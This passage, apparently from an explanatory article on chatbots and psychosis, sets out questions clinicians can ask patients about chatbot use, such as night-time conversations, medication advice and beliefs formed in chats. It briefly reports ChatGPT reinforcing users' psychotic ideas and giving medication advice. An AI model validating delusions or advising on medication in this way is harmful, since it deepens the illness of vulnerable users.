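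### What clinicians should ask

Shen and colleagues advise clinicians to ask patients about chatbot use routinely, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026). Au Yeung and colleagues want clinicians to record the answers too, so researchers can count cases. "Do you use ChatGPT?" is too broad a question, because many patients do and their use is usually harmless. The published cases suggest more specific questions: whether the patient talks to a chatbot at night instead of sleeping, whether it has given advice about medication, whether an important belief developed in those conversations, and whether the patient would be willing to show the log.

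The review *Delusions by design?* also suggests that patients at risk write instructions for a chatbot while they are well. These would list the subjects that have come up in earlier episodes and what the chatbot should do if they return, such as suggesting that the patient call a named relative. Nobody has shown that this works, and a patient who is becoming ill could delete the instructions.

Asking is cheap, but someone has to act on the answer, which nobody did when the Danish student mentioned ChatGPT to emergency staff.
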